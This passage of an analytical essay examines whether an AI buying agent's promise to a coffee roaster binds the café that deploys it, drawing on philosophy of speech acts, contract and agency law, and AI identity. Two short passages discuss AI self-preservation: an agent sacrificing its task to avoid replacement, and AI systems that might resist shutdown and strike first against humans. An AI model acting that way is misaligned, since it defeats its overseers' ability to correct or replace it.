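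Reputation scores look more promising. A wholesale marketplace might rate buying agents out of 100. If the café's agent fell from 97 to 80 after a few missed orders, suppliers might start asking it for payment in advance. This would be bad for the café. It may be bad for the agent too, because the low score gets in the way of its goal of buying good coffee cheaply. But having a goal isn't the same as caring about it. As Green and Michel note, robot vacuum cleaners pursue goals, and we can explain what they do without supposing that they want anything. A closed door that keeps a vacuum cleaner out of the bedroom isn't a misfortune for it. The café's manager could also change the agent's goal to buying tea, and nothing about the agent would suggest that it had lost something it cared about.

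The café could also threaten to replace the agent, which would be a sanction if the agent cared about staying in use. A model may write that it would prefer not to be replaced, but its training text includes many such sentences by people and fictional robots. It would be better evidence if an agent regularly sacrificed its assigned task to avoid replacement, in varied situations and without any hint that it should. Such an agent would arguably care about a property of itself, as Butlin and Viebahn require, but its willingness to sacrifice its task would make it unsuitable for the café.

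This doesn't rule out an agent having something to lose, but the roaster would be unwise to count on it. The café easily meets all three conditions. Roasters talk to each other, the manager hears about it, and a café that suppliers don't trust pays more for its coffee.

### Speaking for someone else

This difference is a reason to treat the promise as the café's, as the proxy view does. A proxy speaker's words count as someone else's speech act. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argued that some software composes its own messages, such as a navigation system that works out a route and puts it into words, whereas a recording or a translation program passes on what someone else has written. But he thought it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, and proposed that law or convention should assign responsibility to a separate person or company. He compared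 this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes.

Nickel also described how a machine's speech can be insincere. Suppose a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. The directions are insincere because someone designed them to mislead. Similarly, if the café's manager told the agent to promise orders until June while planning to switch supplier every month, the insincerity would be the manager's.

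Green and Michel add that a proxy doesn't need all the intentions that speakers normally need, as long as it stays within what its principal is committed to. In their example, a Missouri tax official writes to tell someone that they still owe $198. The demand is the state's, not her own, even if she gave no thought to how the taxpayer would take it. Green and Michel trace responsibility for a machine's speech to its designers, but the tax department in this example and the police in their RobotCop example are the ones using the proxy. It seems better for the roaster, too, to hold the café that uses the agent responsible, since the engineers who trained the agent's model don't know about the café and don't need the 40 kg of coffee.

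Williams and Bayne challenge the proxy view. They argue that it is often unclear who a general-purpose chatbot's principal is, because nobody at the company behind it has chosen or endorsed the particular sentence it produces. This isn't a serious problem for an agent that a café has set up to buy its coffee.

The other problem, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is that there are two kinds of proxy. One kind, such as someone reading out a script, only transmits another person's words. The other kind, a delegate who is free to choose the words, makes her own claims about what the principal thinks, so she needs the mental abilities of an ordinary speaker, and others can hold her to account. The café's agent settled on 40 kg and £15 itself, so it is more like the delegate. The proxy view may therefore not explain the speech of the most capable agents.

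I expect this to matter less for promises than for assertions. An assertion passes on what somebody believes, and the café had no belief about 40 kg until the agent picked the number. But the café can agree in advance to be bound by a number it hasn't seen, just as Jane agreed to go wherever Tom decided. The agent does, however, lack a human delegate's accountability. A human buyer who exceeded her instructions would have to explain herself to the café and probably to the roaster. When an agent exceeds its instructions, the café has to answer for the agent's mistake as well as for its own decision to use the agent.

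### The assistant that is still learning

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that the proxy view fails for chatbots that keep learning after purchase. A responsibility gap is a case where we would normally hold someone responsible but no one meets the conditions for it. In a well-known example from 2004, a lift learns the traffic patterns in an office block and then leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody at the company could have predicted or controlled what it did.

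Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that controls the kitchen and adapts to its owner. The manual warns that it will make mistakes and may need a year to learn. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at 6 pm, but comes home to cold food. Another time, the assistant promises to buy a new Amazon product as soon as it is available, and doesn't. Amazon can check the software and finds that it works, but can't see why the assistant failed or make it learn what this owner needs.

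Löhr accepts the proxy view for ordinary shopping. If someone orders chocolate through the assistant and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he doesn't think Amazon is responsible for everything the assistant says while it is still learning. A promise is made to a particular person, who should be able to complain to whoever made it. Here that seems to be the assistant, which can't be held responsible for anything. Other philosophers have argued that supposed responsibility gaps are often just accidents. Löhr replies that although we can describe an accident without holding anyone responsible, we can hardly make sense of a promise that way.

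He concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot or say that the chatbot never really spoke, which leaves us with no language for what it does. He prefers to broaden the notion.

An obvious reply is that the seller's control and disclaimers leave no gap in responsibility. Amazon couldn't know that this oven would be cold that evening, but it could know that some ovens would be. It also decides whether the assistant may write "I promise" and whether the assistant must confirm that it has scheduled a job. The manual told the owner to expect mistakes, so an owner who relied on the assistant for a dinner party in its first week took a known risk and was unlucky.

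This reply works well for the oven but less well for the purchase. A company shouldn't let its product say "I promise" in the kitchen and then point to a manual page that warns against relying on it. The owner can fairly complain about that, but every other owner has the same complaint, so it isn't about breaking *this* promise. Löhr is right that nobody seems to be the proper target of the more personal complaint.

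But perhaps there was no promise to break. The assistant produced the words of a promise but couldn't make one itself, and nobody had agreed to stand behind those words. Löhr's view that this would leave us unable to describe what happened seems exaggerated, since people can describe alarm clocks that don't ring and weather forecasts that turn out wrong. Williams and Bayne's category of "proto-asserters" also leaves room for something between full speech and mere noise.

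Broadening responsibility would help the owner only if the assistant could put things right. Altehenger and Menges quote the philosopher Christian List's suggestion that assets, guarantees or insurance should back an AI system, so that the system or its legal representatives can pay compensation. That would be useful, but the money would come from whoever had funded the assets or bought the insurance.

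The roaster is in a much better position than the assistant's owner. The café chose the agent to deal with suppliers on its behalf, and the roaster never agreed to the developer's manual. The café can also still do exactly what the agent promised, because the manager can order the 40 kg by phone, whereas Amazon can't go back and heat the dinner.

Löhr's gap also requires that nobody could have predicted or controlled the failure. That may excuse someone from blame, but it doesn't cancel a promise. If the roaster promises a delivery and the van breaks down without warning, the roaster has done nothing wrong but still owes the café its coffee. Likewise, a café that stands behind its agent's promises still owes April's order even if nobody there could have predicted that the agent would skip it.

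The café could avoid this by not standing behind the agent in the first place. If the agent's first message says that every deal is provisional until the manager confirms it, the roaster knows that it doesn't have a promise yet. A disclaimer that the café first mentions in April, after the roaster has bought the beans, has no such effect on what the café morally owes. (Courts have their own rules about disclaimers.)

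### Apologies and making amends

If the roaster complains to the agent, the agent will very likely apologise, because chatbots tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not they have made a mistake. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) give the example of a user who told Microsoft Copilot that one of its answers had cost them $130, without saying what the question had been. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry", understood how frustrating this could be, and wanted to help make things right.

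Magnus and colleagues compare these replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features of such an apology, including that the person apologising acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, is actually the one responsible, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to reform and redress. A bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay" has hardly any of these features. Magnus and colleagues call it a rote apology, and argue that a chatbot's apology is no better, however specific it sounds.

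They argue that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, and that even a chatbot with beliefs about the world might lack the beliefs about *itself* that an apology needs. They also argue that chatbots can't make plans or maintain long-term relationships. If a chatbot does better after apologising, that doesn't show it had a change of heart. Green and Michel similarly hold that an apology is sincere only if the speaker feels regret, so a machine without conscious experience can't apologise sincerely.

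Pretending that a chatbot's apology is real doesn't help much either. We can learn something about trains by treating its statement about train times as testimony, but if we treat its apology as real, we usually learn only about an imaginary remorse. Magnus and colleagues allow that apologies could become informative if a system apologised more for worse mistakes, refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong, or gave a credible signal that it would avoid the same error in future.

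Part of their case assumes a chatbot that keeps no memory after a chat ends. An agent with a memory store can record that it missed April's order, schedule the next two, and place them on time, which is most of what the roaster would want from a promise to reform. But it can't offer compensation unless the café has given it money to spend. It also can't accept responsibility for the café's promise, just as the father's eight-year-old couldn't accept responsibility for an unpaid bill.

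So an apology from the agent is little more than a notice that something has gone wrong. Early notice helps the roaster, but it doesn't repair the breach. For that, someone at the café has to accept that the café broke its promise. The manager might write, "We said we'd order 40 kg on 1 April and we didn't, because nobody had scheduled it. I've placed the order today, and I'll check May's myself." The agent could draft this message and even send it, but if nobody at the café has read it, then, like the bank's recording, it doesn't show that anyone has accepted responsibility.

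### Deciding whom to ask

Several businesses may have contributed to the failure. The café wrote the instructions, a software company may run the agent, and a third company developed the model. An AIhub article points out that the usual way of finding fault is to connect someone's breach of duty to an injury, which assumes that causes are easy to trace. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) warns of the opposite danger, that people may be unfairly blamed for things they couldn't control. At the café, that person might be a barista whose name is on the ordering account.

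It helps to ask who could have foreseen the failure, who could have prevented it, and who can repair it now.

| Why April's order failed | Who could have foreseen and prevented it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager told the agent to switch to the cheapest supplier each month | The manager | The café, by ordering |
| Nothing was set to start a run on 1 April | The software company if it advertised repeat orders, otherwise the café | The café, by ordering; whoever runs the scheduler, by fixing it |
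| A new version of the model ignored the stored note about the promise | The software company, by testing the new version first | The café, by ordering; the software company, by correcting the agent |
| The roaster changed its email address and told nobody | The roaster | The roaster, by accepting the order late |

Unless the roaster was at fault, it should go to the café first, because the café can place the order no matter what went wrong. The roaster doesn't need to investigate the café's software. If the software company was at fault, the café can take that up with the company afterwards.

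Foresight and prevention matter more for deciding how much blame someone deserves. A manager who tested the agent on a hundred orders and set an alert for missed ones deserves much less blame than one who never checked, though both still owe the coffee.

They also help when an agent promises something its principal never gave it authority to promise. Suppose the café's agent had promised to buy from no other roaster for five years. The café hadn't agreed to be bound by such a promise, so it may not owe the roaster five years of exclusive buying. But only the café could have limited the agent or told the roaster what the limits were, so it should at least cover what the roaster lost by reasonably believing the promise. If the promise was so strange that any trader would have checked it, the roaster should have done so.

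The hardest case is an agent that no one answers for. It trades under no business's name and pays from an account that no one admits to controlling. Nickel allowed that responsibility for a machine's speech might lie with nobody, and this would be such a case. The roaster has no one to call once April's order has failed, so it needs to find out who answers for the agent before it buys any beans.

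## Finding who is legally bound by an agent's agreement

Courts decide whether two businesses have a contract mainly by looking at what each reasonably led the other to believe. If the roaster sues over April's order, a judge will normally hold the café to the deal as long as the café's messages would look like agreement to a reasonable supplier and the roaster agreed in return. The roaster won't have to show that the agent meant what it wrote, or that it is capable of meaning anything. It is harder to decide when the café can escape the deal because its agent made a mistake or ignored its instructions.

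### How a contract forms when nobody reads it

Lawyers call this the objective test of agreement. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who wanted old ones. The judges held that the trainer's mistake about the oats' age didn't release him from the contract, even if the farmer had noticed it. The trainer would be released only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats.

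The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) reviews this case and later ones about machines. In 1971 Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and that a customer accepts by paying. In 2007 an English court held that an insurance policy issued by software, using criteria the insurers had set, bound the insurer even if nobody there yet knew the policy existed. The café has done much the same by giving suppliers a program to deal with.

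The agent's sentence is probably only an offer until the roaster accepts it, and a contract under English law also requires consideration. Replying "Thanks!" might not accept the offer or provide consideration, but a reply such as "Agreed, we'll supply 40 kg a month at £15 until June" does both.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes clear that programs can form contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The main provision is section 14. The Massachusetts version, published by the Massachusetts General Court as *Section 14*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person.

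The official comments on the Act explain that the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order when stock falls to a set level. The order is the owner's act, just as if an employee had typed it. However, section 14 only establishes that a contract can form this way. Ordinary contract law still determines whether one did and what its terms are.

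The Act also protects people who make an error when dealing with a program. If the roaster types "400 kg" instead of "40 kg" and the café's agent gives it no chance to correct the error, the roaster can withdraw, provided it promptly reports the error, returns anything it received and hasn't benefited. This rule doesn't cover the agent's errors, which fall under the general law of mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one shows how governments are likely to treat AI agents. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide, which describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Four of its articles would matter to the roaster:

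- Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract *solely* because no human reviewed what the system did.
- Article 7 lets the parties agree whose act a system's output is. If they haven't, it is the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the output was unexpected.
- Article 8, which countries can leave out, stops a party from relying on an output that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected, if the party knew or should have known that the other side didn't expect it.
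- Article 10 stops a business from excusing a breach of the law just by pointing out that it used an automated system.

Under article 7, the promise to buy coffee would almost certainly be the café's, even if a software company runs the agent. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

Article 8 would help the café if its agent ordered 4,000 kg in one month. That would cost £60,000, and any roaster that knew the café would realise something had gone wrong. An order for 48 kg might surprise the manager just as much, but the roaster would have no reason to question it, so the café would have to pay.

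### The airline chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had written. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within days, but the airline refused the refund.

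Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one part of it against another.

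People often cite the case as showing that a chatbot's promises bind the company. In fact, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise. Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed a duty of care;
2. its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
3. it had been careless in making the statement;
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement; and
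5. this caused a loss.

The tribunal found that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02 (all amounts in Canadian dollars).

The ground of liability would make a large difference to the roaster. Damages for a misleading statement would normally cover only the £70 it loses by reselling April's beans. Damages for breach of contract would also cover the £280 it would have made on the £600 order, less whatever it saved by not roasting and delivering. (Moffatt's award happened to equal the value of the refund the chatbot had described.)

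Misrepresentation is also hard to apply to "I will order 40 kg". Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed an existing refund policy, whereas the agent was describing a future order. The roaster would have a better case if the agent had written "I've set up a standing order" when it hadn't.

*Moffatt* doesn't settle much beyond its facts. A small-claims tribunal decided it, and Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a properly drafted disclaimer would have worked. But the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the same argument would probably fail for a café.

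### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In *Smith v Hughes*, the farmer's position depended on what he knew. When two programs make a deal, both parties may be unaware of it until later, so the judges in *Quoine* had to decide whose knowledge counts.

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore for cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 was a company that traded there using its own software. The disputed trades came about as follows:

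1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its own programs. The program could no longer obtain outside prices, and the supply of orders on the exchange gradually dried up.
2. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay what they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.
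3. That price came from B2C2's program. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders to calculate a realistic one.

The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so the two customers paid roughly 250 times too much. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about.

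A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this defence. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he or anyone else running the program had learned up to the moment of the trades. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority added that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

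Jonathan Mance disagreed, and would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. That was easy to answer, because Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

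The majority's rule is difficult to apply to a language model. Suppose the roaster also uses an agent, which quotes £1.50 a kilo instead of its list price of £15. The café's agent immediately accepts the quote for 40 kg, a total of £60. A human buyer who noticed the error couldn't hold the roaster to that price. But nobody programmed the café's agent to accept £1.50, and the manager hasn't seen the quote. If a court considered only what people at the café knew, the café might keep its bargain, however obvious the mistake was.

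Mance's test works better here, because any coffee buyer would recognise £1.50 as an error. Article 8 of the Model Law would probably lead to the same result, since it covers what the café *should* have known. The majority confined its rule to deterministic programs, so courts can still treat AI agents differently. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

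### Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

So far, this section has treated the café's software as a tool, like a fax machine. The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others. The shared word "agent" can lead people to apply its rules to AI agents too.

Deborah DeMott, a leading authority on agency law, argues against this in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She was the sole Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of the subject. As Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, explains, DeMott regards an AI agent as an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, and not as the legal agent of either. Her main reasons are:

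- Agency is a relationship between two *persons*, both of whom consent to it.
- The agent owes the principal duties, such as loyalty, and acts under the principal's control.
- The agent may have to pay for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own.

Software isn't a legal person and has no assets, however sophisticated it becomes. Mik adds that legislatures decide whether to grant legal personhood.

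Most lawyers seem to agree that AI agents don't meet the common-law definition of an agent, according to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025). But some scholars still want to use parts of agency law. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, and separately Lauren Scholz, suggest treating AI agents as "constructive agents", so that courts would apply agency rules to them as though they were legal agents. Kolt himself uses agency law to analyse the problems of delegating work to AI, without claiming that it applies directly. He mentions a possible compromise in which the case for agency rules grows stronger as systems become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman thinks almost the opposite, that agency law stops being useful just when the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble.

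*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) treats agency law as a list of harms to prevent. The law controls human agents partly through the threat of financial liability, which does little to deter software. But engineers can control software in ways that employers can't control staff, such as by limiting which actions a program can take or making it disclose its principal's identity to everyone it deals with.

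DeMott's view seems right about the café's agent, which never consented to anything and couldn't pay if the roaster sued it. Treating it as a full legal agent could hurt the roaster. When a human agent signs a contract without saying she represents anyone, she becomes a party to it herself. If software did the same, that rule would make it a party to the contract, though it has no money to pay the roaster.

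The two approaches also differ over knowledge. Agency law normally treats a principal as knowing whatever relevant facts its agent knows. DeMott notes that this could simplify lawsuits about AI, but it might also mean that a café "knew" everything its agent had processed. Mik is wary of the idea, partly because it is hard to extract a model's stored information from its weights. A narrower rule could avoid that difficulty by covering only what appeared in the agent's context window and logs, which people can read and which would include the £1.50 quote.

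### When the agent exceeds its budget

Agency law still helps decide how far a business is bound by what someone does in its name. It distinguishes two kinds of authority.

*Actual authority* depends on what the principal has communicated to the agent. It includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier for $150, though others cost $100 and $75. The boss didn't mention cost, and speed mattered most, so the assistant probably had authority to spend $150.

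*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal has led the other side to believe, so an agent can't create it just by announcing that it has a large budget. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think it had authorised, even if it hadn't.

Now suppose the café's manager told the agent to spend no more than £500 a month on coffee. By agreeing to buy 40 kg at £15 per kg, the agent committed the café to £600. It had no actual authority to do this, because no reasonable human buyer with those instructions would think £600 was allowed. Asking about a human buyer avoids the question of whether the software believed anything. If the manager had written only "keep us stocked with good coffee", £600 might have been within the agent's implied authority.

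Whether the café has to honour the deal then depends on what the roaster could see:

| What happened | Actual authority | Apparent authority | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent agrees to £450 a month | Yes | Usually | The café must honour the deal |
| It agrees to £600; the limit is private, and the café has paid for similar orders before | No | Yes | The café must honour the deal |
| It agrees to £600; the manager had told suppliers that anything above £500 needs her approval | No | No | No deal unless the manager approves it |
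| It agrees to £60,000 for one month | No | No, because any supplier would ask questions | No deal |

Mik doubts that apparent authority is needed here. If the agent is a tool, its message is the café's message, and the café is responsible for it without any further doctrine. She also points out that people dealing with a company's shopping bot may not see the bot and the company as separate. The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't see them that way. Apparent authority makes sense only if the other side believes it is dealing with a representative.

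In the four cases above, treating the agent as a tool would usually lead to the same results. If the manager has told suppliers about the £500 limit, a reasonable roaster wouldn't take a message about £600 as the café's final agreement. But on the agency view, the roaster has to show that the café gave the agent authority or appeared to. On the tool view, the message is the café's from the start, and the café has to explain why the roaster shouldn't have relied on it. The tool view seems fairer when the café has deployed software it can't fully predict, because the roaster can't see the agent's instructions.

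### New statutes and rulings

Legislators and courts have begun to deal with AI agents directly, though mostly in disputes about harm and access rather than broken agreements. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), drawing on a law firm's analysis, describes a California statute, AB 316, that took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. In California, this rules out an argument very close to Air Canada's.

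In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but the court held that the agent also needed Amazon's. An appeal was pending in June. If the decision stands, a marketplace could be entitled to block a café's agent even if the café had given it full authority to buy.

Another court has allowed discrimination claims to proceed against the software company Workday, on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. That theory would make Workday directly liable, as well as the employers. DeMott's objections seem less serious here because Workday is a legal person with assets.

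*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of contract terms that businesses can adopt themselves. The European Law Institute had not yet approved it in May, but the café and the roaster can already put in writing whose messages are binding, up to what amount, and what happens if an agent makes an obvious error.

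### Letting AI systems make contracts of their own

All these rules trace an agent's agreement back to a person or a company. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that more advanced systems should themselves be able to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can.

Salib and Goldstein's main reason for making contracts with AI systems enforceable is human safety, not the welfare of AI. They imagine AI systems about as capable as people, some with goals that conflict with ours. Such a system might expect humans to shut it down or alter it, and humans might expect it to resist. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace. A promise to pay an AI system for its work is worth little to the system if no court will enforce it. Salib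 and Goldstein argue that enforceable contracts would let the two sides trade in small, repeated deals, and that each would come to gain more from trade than from conflict. Their later paper, *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025), adds an economic case.

The proposal fits Schelling's remark that a corporation's right to be sued is a power to make promises. People might more readily trust an AI system that they could sue. But the argument depends on AI systems having their own goals and being able to use money to pursue them. The café's agent buys coffee for someone else, so its case gives little reason to adopt the proposal now.

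Lack of assets is an obstacle to holding an agent itself liable. Hoppe (2026) points out in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that AI systems can manage assets but can't own them, and that nobody can sue them when a deal collapses. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would change both rules. Even then, if the café gave its agent an account holding £200 and the agent promised to spend £600 a month until June, the right to sue the agent would be worth at most £200. The assets or insurance that Christian List suggested for AI systems would have to increase with the amount each agent promised.

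Enforcing an agreement against an agent would be difficult even if the agent had enough money to pay. A court can order a bank to pay from an account, but it couldn't rely much on the agent's answers under oath. The court would also need to know which running program owned the account, and whether a copy or a newer version had inherited the debt. Losing money also might not deter the agent. Salib and Goldstein offer a partial answer, which is that a system that needed money for its own projects would have a reason to avoid losing it.

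The most serious practical worry is that businesses would use such rights to shift liability to their agents. A café could have its agent sign every contract in the agent's own name, keep the coffee from good deals and let the agent default on bad ones. Air Canada's argument would then have a legal basis. Company law has long faced a similar problem, because owners can set up a company with very little money and let it fail. Lenders often respond by asking the owners to guarantee the company's debts.

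Legislators could prevent much of this by making the agent liable in addition to its user. The roaster could then claim first against the agent's account and then against the café for the rest. Without such a rule, a roaster that receives a contract in the agent's name alone should also ask for the café's signature.

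## Working out which system made the promise and whether it still exists

The roaster can usually pursue the café without knowing how the café's software works. But suppose the agent itself owes the orders, either because it can make promises or because a future law lets AI systems make their own contracts. On 1 April the roaster writes to the café's purchasing address and gets a reply. Before complaining to whatever replied, the roaster should find out whether it is the system that made the promise in March.

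An AI agent has parts that its operator can replace, copy or restore separately, and "the agent" could refer to several of them. It can therefore be unclear which system made a promise and whether that system still exists. This problem doesn't arise with a human buyer, who has one body and keeps her memories with her.

### Five candidates

Whatever owes April's order must have existed on 3 March, still exist when the order is due, and be distinct from the agents that buy coffee for other cafés. Most of the candidates fail at least one of these modest requirements.

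The model's weights fail the last test. A café in another town may run its buying agent on the same model, and nobody thinks that café owes the roaster anything. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports further objections from the philosopher David Chalmers: a model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conditions for one set of beliefs and desires to fit. The hardware isn't a better candidate, because one chip may process many conversations at once and one conversation may move between data centres.

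A single conversation is more distinctive. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is one cart even though servers around the world maintain it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process one step of the same chat, and he argues that only the transcript connects the steps. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for each piece of text and reuses them later. In one experiment they cite, a model wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It selected "rabbit" before starting the line, and this choice influenced the words leading up to the rhyme,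 much as an intention would.

A conversation may be unified enough to intend something. But the café's conversation took a few minutes in March, and the promise runs until June. If the transcript still exists, someone could reopen the conversation in April. The same model would reprocess the text and rebuild almost the same internal states, including anything that worked like an intention to order. If nobody reopens it, this candidate isn't there when the order falls due.

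An agent with a memory store does better. Its notes differ from those of every other café's agent, and it meets all three requirements for as long as those notes last.

The promisor might also be a character that the model plays. The AI developer Anthropic holds that users of an AI assistant mainly interact with an "Assistant persona". Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that each stable character is a single mind, present wherever a given model plays it. They imagine a user who grows attached to a character called Aura, loses the account, and coaxes Aura out of the same model in a new conversation. It seems natural to say that the user has partly recovered the old Aura. However, the same helpful assistant character buys coffee for other cafés as well as this one, so the character has the same problem as the weights.

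In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) place the character in the exchange between one user and whichever models reply. They argue that it has a mind if crediting it with beliefs and desires is the best way to predict how the conversation will go. This character is distinctive and could survive a change of model. But it would be an odd party to hold to a promise, because the roaster helps to sustain it by writing to it.

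The remaining candidate is the account or deployment, which consists of the café's registration with the software company and its purchasing address, payment details, instructions and order history. An account is clearly not a mind, but it meets all three requirements more dependably than the other candidates.

The right answer may depend on the purpose. *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a huge clonal aspen, where the individual could be one trunk or everything that shares the same genes. Someone concerned with AI welfare would look for whatever has preferences. The roaster is looking for a debtor, and the only serious candidates are the account and the agent together with its memory store.

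### What happens to each candidate

Suppose the café wipes the agent's memory, changes the model, makes copies, or restores a backup from 1 March, two days before the promise.

| Candidate | Memory wiped | Model upgraded | Agent copied into three | Backup restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unchanged | Replaced | The same weights run all three | Unchanged, unless the backup uses an older model |
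| One conversation | Lost if the transcript goes too | Continues, according to Chalmers; ends, according to Beckmann and Butlin | Three branches with a shared beginning | Missing from the agent's records |
| Agent with memory store | Lost, or reduced to its instructions | Continues if the new model gets the notes | Three equal claimants | An earlier state that has promised nothing |
| Character | Continues | May change | The same character three times | Continues |
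| Account | Continues | Continues | Still one account, unless the café opens more | Continues, and sent emails still show the promise |

Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about upgrades because a new model can't use the old model's stored results. It has to read the transcript afresh and form its own, and might end the rhyming line with a different word. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind has taken over, but Chalmers thinks it is enough that the new model inherits the conversation. Losing the stored results matters less for April's order than for the rhyme, because the plan to order should be in a written note that either model can read, though the new model may not act on it.

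Restoring a backup can also bring back the record of a promise that no longer binds. If the roaster cancels May's order on 20 April and the café then restores a backup from 10 April, the agent will place the May order even though neither business is still bound by it. Restoring the backup changes the agent's record of what it owes without undoing the cancellation.

### Forgetting a promise

People need memory to keep a promise, but they are normally still bound by one they have forgotten, like the friend in Singh's example who forgets the lift to the airport.

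According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, John Locke held that people are accountable only for actions they are now conscious of having done. This implies that people who forget their crimes deserve no punishment, a view that the philosopher Peter Geach called "morally repugnant". Geach seems right, and the case against Locke is at least as strong for promises. If Locke's view applied to them, a borrower who forgot a loan would no longer owe the money.

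But a person who forgets a promise still has the same body, character and bank account, all of which connect her to it. Beckmann and Butlin describe a television series, *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an uploaded engineer called Chanda and wipe his memory every night. We recognise him each morning by his skills, temperament and values. If Chanda promised a colleague a favour on Monday, it is at least plausible that he still owes it on Tuesday.

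If the café's manager deletes the agent's notes and old conversations on 10 March, the weights and the character remain, but every other customer of the same model has those too. The notes distinguished this agent from the others, so deleting them seems closer to removing a debtor than to making a debtor forget. Unless something else connects the March and April systems, the April system has no more to do with the promise than another café's agent does.

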